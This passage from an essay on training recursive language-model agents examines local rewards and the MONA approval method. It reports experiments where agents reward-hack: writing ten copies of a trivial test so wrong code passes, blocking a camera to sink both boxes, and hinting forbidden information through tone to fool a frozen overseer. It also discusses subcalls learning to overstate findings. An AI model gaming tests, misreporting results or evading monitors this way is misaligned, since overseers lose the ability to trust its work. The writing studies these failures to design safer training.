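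### When nobody can check the subtask

The practical case for local rewards rests mainly on TextCraft-Synth. In this game, a program can check exactly whether a subcall made the planks, and making them nearly always helps the caller. Even in this game, though, the subcalls share one inventory, so a child could finish its own job by using up something another child needs, and its local reward wouldn't include the loss.

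A purely local reward can also leave a model unable to combine steps that are good individually. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) describes training a model to complete jobs that took several calls to outside tools. When the model was rewarded only for the accuracy of individual calls, the calls became nearly perfect, but it lost the ability to coordinate them. When it was rewarded only for the overall sequence, it made calls in the right order but with the wrong contents. Using both rewards together worked best.

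One model took these steps in a single run, so they are only loosely comparable to subcalls in a tree. But they are another case in which a reward for the whole job made the parts worse, because the broken calls kept a reasonable form but stopped making sense.

The published experiments don't compare the two kinds of reward on tasks without exact checks. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents beat a single agent on the research questions, by 40 per cent to 24, and on the game transcripts, by 0.320 to 0.203. But they have no version of either experiment in which every subcall received the root reward, and Lyu and colleagues have none for the shared kitchen. Their results show that a tree can learn from judged subtasks, but not that judged local rewards work better than a shared one.

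When no judge is available either, *Recursive Agent Optimization* uses the root's success as the subcall's reward. Every subcall rewarded this way again has the 121-node credit horizon that local rewards were supposed to shorten, even though the method and most of the code stay the same.

The contract reader would need both kinds of reward. A developer can check whether a subcall quoted clause 41 accurately, and can score a probability if courts or lawyers have already settled what enough similar clauses mean. Nobody has correct answers to check against for whether a clause is unusually risky for the buyer, or which of forty pages of definitions deserves a closer look. A lawyer would most want an independent opinion on these questions, but they are also where a developer would find one hardest to reward.

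## Rewarding a subcall for foreseen usefulness instead of results

A lawyer can read a subcall's comment on a risky clause and judge how useful it looks, even with no correct answer to check it against. If a developer trains the subcall on that judgement, the judgement serves as an approval reward, which an overseer gives before anyone has seen the consequences. A local reward covers only how well a reply answers the question in its prompt, but an overseer giving approval can also credit parts of the reply that may help later, such as a warning that nobody asked for.

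MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains agents on scores for foreseen usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it for future agents whose plans people may be unable to check.

### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted judge

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step by its return, which includes all the later rewards. Under MONA, the same step gets only

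r_i + u_i

where r_i is the reward that arrives with the step itself and u_i is the overseer's approval of it.

In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can produce foresight. Optimization can produce it by reinforcing a step that leads to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. The reward can also produce it, when an overseer thinks ahead and scores the step accordingly. MONA keeps only the second, so training favours a long-term plan only if the overseer can see the point of each step. Implementing MONA takes little new code. The software cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval scores and then updates the model as usual.

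MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which is cheating that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to choose a step in order to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of that step, for instance by making a bad step look good.

### Tests that are easy to pass

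In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The code's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for being valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem.

The model in training was also Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and used their own tests for each problem. Both training methods used the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike MONA, also gave the tests credit for the code's later reward.

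After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to cheat by writing tests that incorrect code could pass. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more of the measured reward but did worse on the researchers' own tests.

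This resembles the conflict between a child and its caller. One step writes tests for a later step to use, and rewarding it for the later step's success trains the model to write tests that make success easy.

In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025) pointed out that ten copies of a correct test are all correct, so they should get full marks under MONA too. Lindner's best guess is that the model scoring the tests gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried a reward for correctness alone. Lindner would still expect MONA to work with one, because training wouldn't favor lazy tests and the model probably wouldn't start out writing them.

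So MONA can remove the pressure towards a bad plan, but any pressure towards a good one has to come from the overseer's preferences or the model's existing habits.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that fits into one step. The model sometimes wrote code with a special case for each test, a behavior the length penalty was meant to discourage.

### Blocking the camera

A second experiment used a much simpler agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

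To compute the approval score, Farquhar and colleagues first trained an expert to push in one box and stop. They then scored each of the agent's moves by the expert's expected reward from the resulting position. Blocking the camera doesn't help the expert finish its task, so the move earns no extra approval.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that the original team released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of attempts and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent of attempts.

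In another test, the agent always cheated at the start of training, and training with MONA made it stop. So MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

The team also varied how many steps ahead it trained the agent to look and added random errors to the approval scores. With accurate scores, looking one step ahead was enough. With noisy scores, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but if it looked too far, it learned to block the camera. Lindner puts the safe range at roughly five to fifteen steps. He thinks an overseer with a consistent bias could cause more trouble than these random errors.

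In a third experiment, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass disguised forbidden information to its next step, while a model trained with MONA did not.

### Approving a reply before the caller reads it

Nobody seems to have trained a recursive language model with MONA, but how to do it is fairly clear. When the subcall on clause 41 finishes, the software pauses, sends the subcall's prompt and reply to an overseer, and records the overseer's score before giving the reply to the root. The subcall's advantage is its score minus the average score of other replies to the same prompt. The final answer the lawyer receives doesn't affect the subcall's update.

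The root's final answer still gets the root reward, because that reward comes directly from the answer. Everything the root wrote earlier, including its prompts for subcalls, gets approval instead.

Rewarding foreseen usefulness could shorten credit horizons more than local rewards do. In the 121-node tree, a local reward left each node just below the root with a credit horizon of 40 nodes. If an overseer scores each instruction and reply before anyone acts on it, each node's horizon includes only that node. This requires a lot of scoring, so a developer might score only finished replies and use that score for everything a node wrote along the way. But then a node's horizon would again include all the calls below it.

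Lindner advises making the scored step as large as possible without letting the model do serious harm, or set up a plan for it, within one step. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. Suppose one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another has −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second and ends with −91.

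In the earlier example of a clause with even odds and a cautious root, an overseer who asks which report the clause supports will prefer 0.5 to 1.0, so the child learns to report 0.5. But an overseer who knows how the root behaves and asks which report will earn the tree more reward will prefer 1.0, so the child learns to overstate again.

### When approval becomes the root reward again

The second overseer has in effect recreated the shared reward, and a short calculation shows why. Let Q(c, y) be the average root reward when the child reads the prompt *c* and writes the reply *y*. As in the earlier gradient calculation, this average is all that matters to the child's expected gradient under a shared reward. Leaving out the baseline, that gradient is

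E[ Q(c, y) · ∇ log π(y | c) ]

Under approval, the overseer's score u(c, y) takes the place of Q(c, y). The difference between the two gradients is therefore

E[ (u(c, y) − Q(c, y)) · ∇ log π(y | c) ]

If the approval score equals the expected root reward, this difference is zero, and the child receives the same training on average as under a shared reward.

A developer could end up rewarding foreseen usefulness by accident. Human approval is expensive, so she might train a model to predict it and then improve the predictions with data on which trees succeeded. If she fits the predictions to the root reward by squared error, the best fit is Q(c, y). Reinforcement learning researchers call such a predictor a critic and use it deliberately, because it gives a less noisy signal than individual results. For the clause with even odds, the critic would score the honest report at 0.3 and the overstated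 one at 0.5. The child would learn to overstate, probably in fewer attempts than with the raw root reward.

The results of earlier runs shape the child through the critic, but checking the child's credit horizon wouldn't reveal this. Nothing that happens in a run after the child replies can change the reply's score, so the training is myopic by definition. A developer who relies on approval therefore has to check how the scores were made as well as when the overseer gave them.

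Ngo's Q* argument against myopic training relies on the same fact, and Filan makes the point about MONA directly. Farquhar and colleagues present it as an advantage, since MONA finds an optimal policy if approval reflects how well an optimal agent could do from each position. They also prove that if approval reflects how well an imperfect expert would do, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next step by the expert's own estimates instead of copying the expert's choices. If a developer then makes the improved agent the new expert and repeats the process, she is doing policy iteration, a standard way to optimize over the whole horizon.

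The protection comes from *u* differing consistently from *Q*, as it does when an overseer never gives credit for overstatement. Random errors around *Q* give no protection because they average out.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They might look like this for the contract reader:

| Source of approval | Basis of a subcall's score |
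|---|---|
| Overseer's own plan | Whether the reply would help the lawyer if she finished the job herself |
| Overseer's prediction | Whether she thinks it will help, assuming the model carries on |
| A stronger predictor | What a prediction market or research team expects |
| Overseer finishes the job | How good the lawyer's answer is after she uses the reply |
| Model finishes the job in simulation | How good a simulated tree's answer is |
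| The real run | The root reward itself |

They tested a version of the fourth in the experiment with disguised information. A frozen model stood in for the overseer and finished the job, and its result became the approval score. The cheating returned because the model in training learned to hint at the forbidden information through the tone of its text, and the frozen model responded to the hints. Freezing the root and scoring subcalls by the root's answers would create the same problem.

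Filan thinks the dangerous overseer is one who can predict that a step will succeed but can't see how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the success has no reason to approve the step, and one who understands that the success depends on cheating will reject it. Lindner doubts that a person would often predict success without understanding it, but he agrees that a prediction market could. A model fitted to outcomes could easily do so too, by learning that replies of 1.0 tend to precede high rewards without learning that the clause doesn't support those replies.

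### When the caller gives the approval

The caller is itself trained on the root reward, which is a reason against making it the overseer. It does have some advantages in that role, since it wrote the question, has the context showing why the answer is needed, and is already running.

Suppose the root scores each reply and asks again when the score is below a pass mark. If it accepts an honest report of 0.5, it abstains and earns 0.3. If it rejects that report and keeps asking until it gets 1.0, it answers and earns 0.5, before subtracting anything for the extra calls. The root reward therefore trains the root to fail the honest report. The child is trained on those scores, so it learns to overstate even though its own update includes no later result.

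Commenters on Farquhar and colleagues' post discussed a similar problem. One suggested letting a weaker, more trusted model make the decisions and rewarding a stronger model for advice the weaker one approved. Another replied that if the weaker model is also trained to complete the task, it will learn to accept all the stronger model's advice and stop acting as a constraint.

The problem is smaller if the caller's scores are used only to train the child and don't affect the current run. The root reward then doesn't favor any particular way of scoring. But the caller scores replies with the same weights it uses to decide which replies to prefer, so what it has learned about earning rewards could still influence its scores.

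A safer overseer would be a person, or a separate model that is never trained on the root reward. Even then, if a developer tries ten overseers and keeps the one whose trees get the most answers right, the approval scores will contain some information about outcomes.

### Heath's tests of learned approval

In a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the grid experiment's expert with learned approval. He trained two small classifiers on sample attempts. One estimated the probability that a move came from an attempt at the intended task, and the other estimated the probability that it came from a cheating attempt. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. He also made versions of the expert's scores with random or systematic errors.

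The agent did not return to heavy cheating in any of the learned-approval runs. In the best run, it never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original MONA.

That run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about thirty attempts of the maximum length, while the original training took about a million steps. An agent that rarely finishes a task may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath makes this point too, and says his overseer may have been too weak to teach the agent much. A useful check would be to stop ordinary reinforcement learning after 1,536 steps and see whether that agent cheats.

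The classifiers also learned from examples of the trick they were supposed to discourage. This makes the test easier than the problem MONA was designed for, in which the overseer doesn't recognise the cheating. Most configurations had only one training run, and language models helped write the code and run some of the experiments. Heath didn't rerun the original comparison between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning at full length.

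He also leaves for future work the two methods that complete the task in simulation. His experiment therefore shows how much a weak overseer can reduce performance, but it doesn't test whether approval fitted to the root reward brings back the distortion.

### Good steps that look bad

An overseer can reward only what she recognises as useful, so MONA may prevent a model from learning good ideas that nobody else would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think a model trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

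Filan thinks the example is less damaging than it seems. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators quickly began to understand it. A player may need to look about ten moves ahead to see why some of the surprising openings that later programs discovered work, but games often last around 200 moves. Filan suggests training a Go program on a good amateur's judgements to see how far it could surpass its teacher.

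Lindner mainly replies that people can judge ideas better than they can produce them. He often reads research proposals that he can tell are good but would never have come up with. A team of experts could debate a difficult case, and the model could explain its reasoning before they score it. He also points out that developers already train chatbots much this way, by having people rate one response at a time.

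Filan raises a harder case, an unusual business plan that a simulator predicts will succeed. If the overseer doesn't trust the prediction and gives the plan a low score, the model may never learn a strategy that would have worked. Trusting the prediction would make approval depend more on outcomes, which would weaken the protection.

Lindner accepts a trade-off. He doesn't claim that MONA could match the best results of ordinary reinforcement learning when the reward is well specified, but he hopes it could still produce systems well beyond human ability, good enough to do useful work such as alignment research. No experiment has shown that it can. In early 2025, he and his colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because they thought the risks were still limited and the loss of performance was hard to justify.

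Foresight may be particularly difficult in a tree, because the value of one reply can depend on others that the overseer hasn't seen. For example, the subcall reading the payment schedule might mention that the buyer's last instalment is due a week after the takeover. This seems irrelevant unless another subcall has found that clause 41 doesn't apply while a payment is outstanding. An overseer who scores the replies one at a time would probably mark the detail down. A shared reward could credit it in principle, but if the detail matters in only a few contracts, learning its value might take thousands of attempts. The overseer could instead read all sixty replies together before the root does, but she would then have to read almost everything the root reads.
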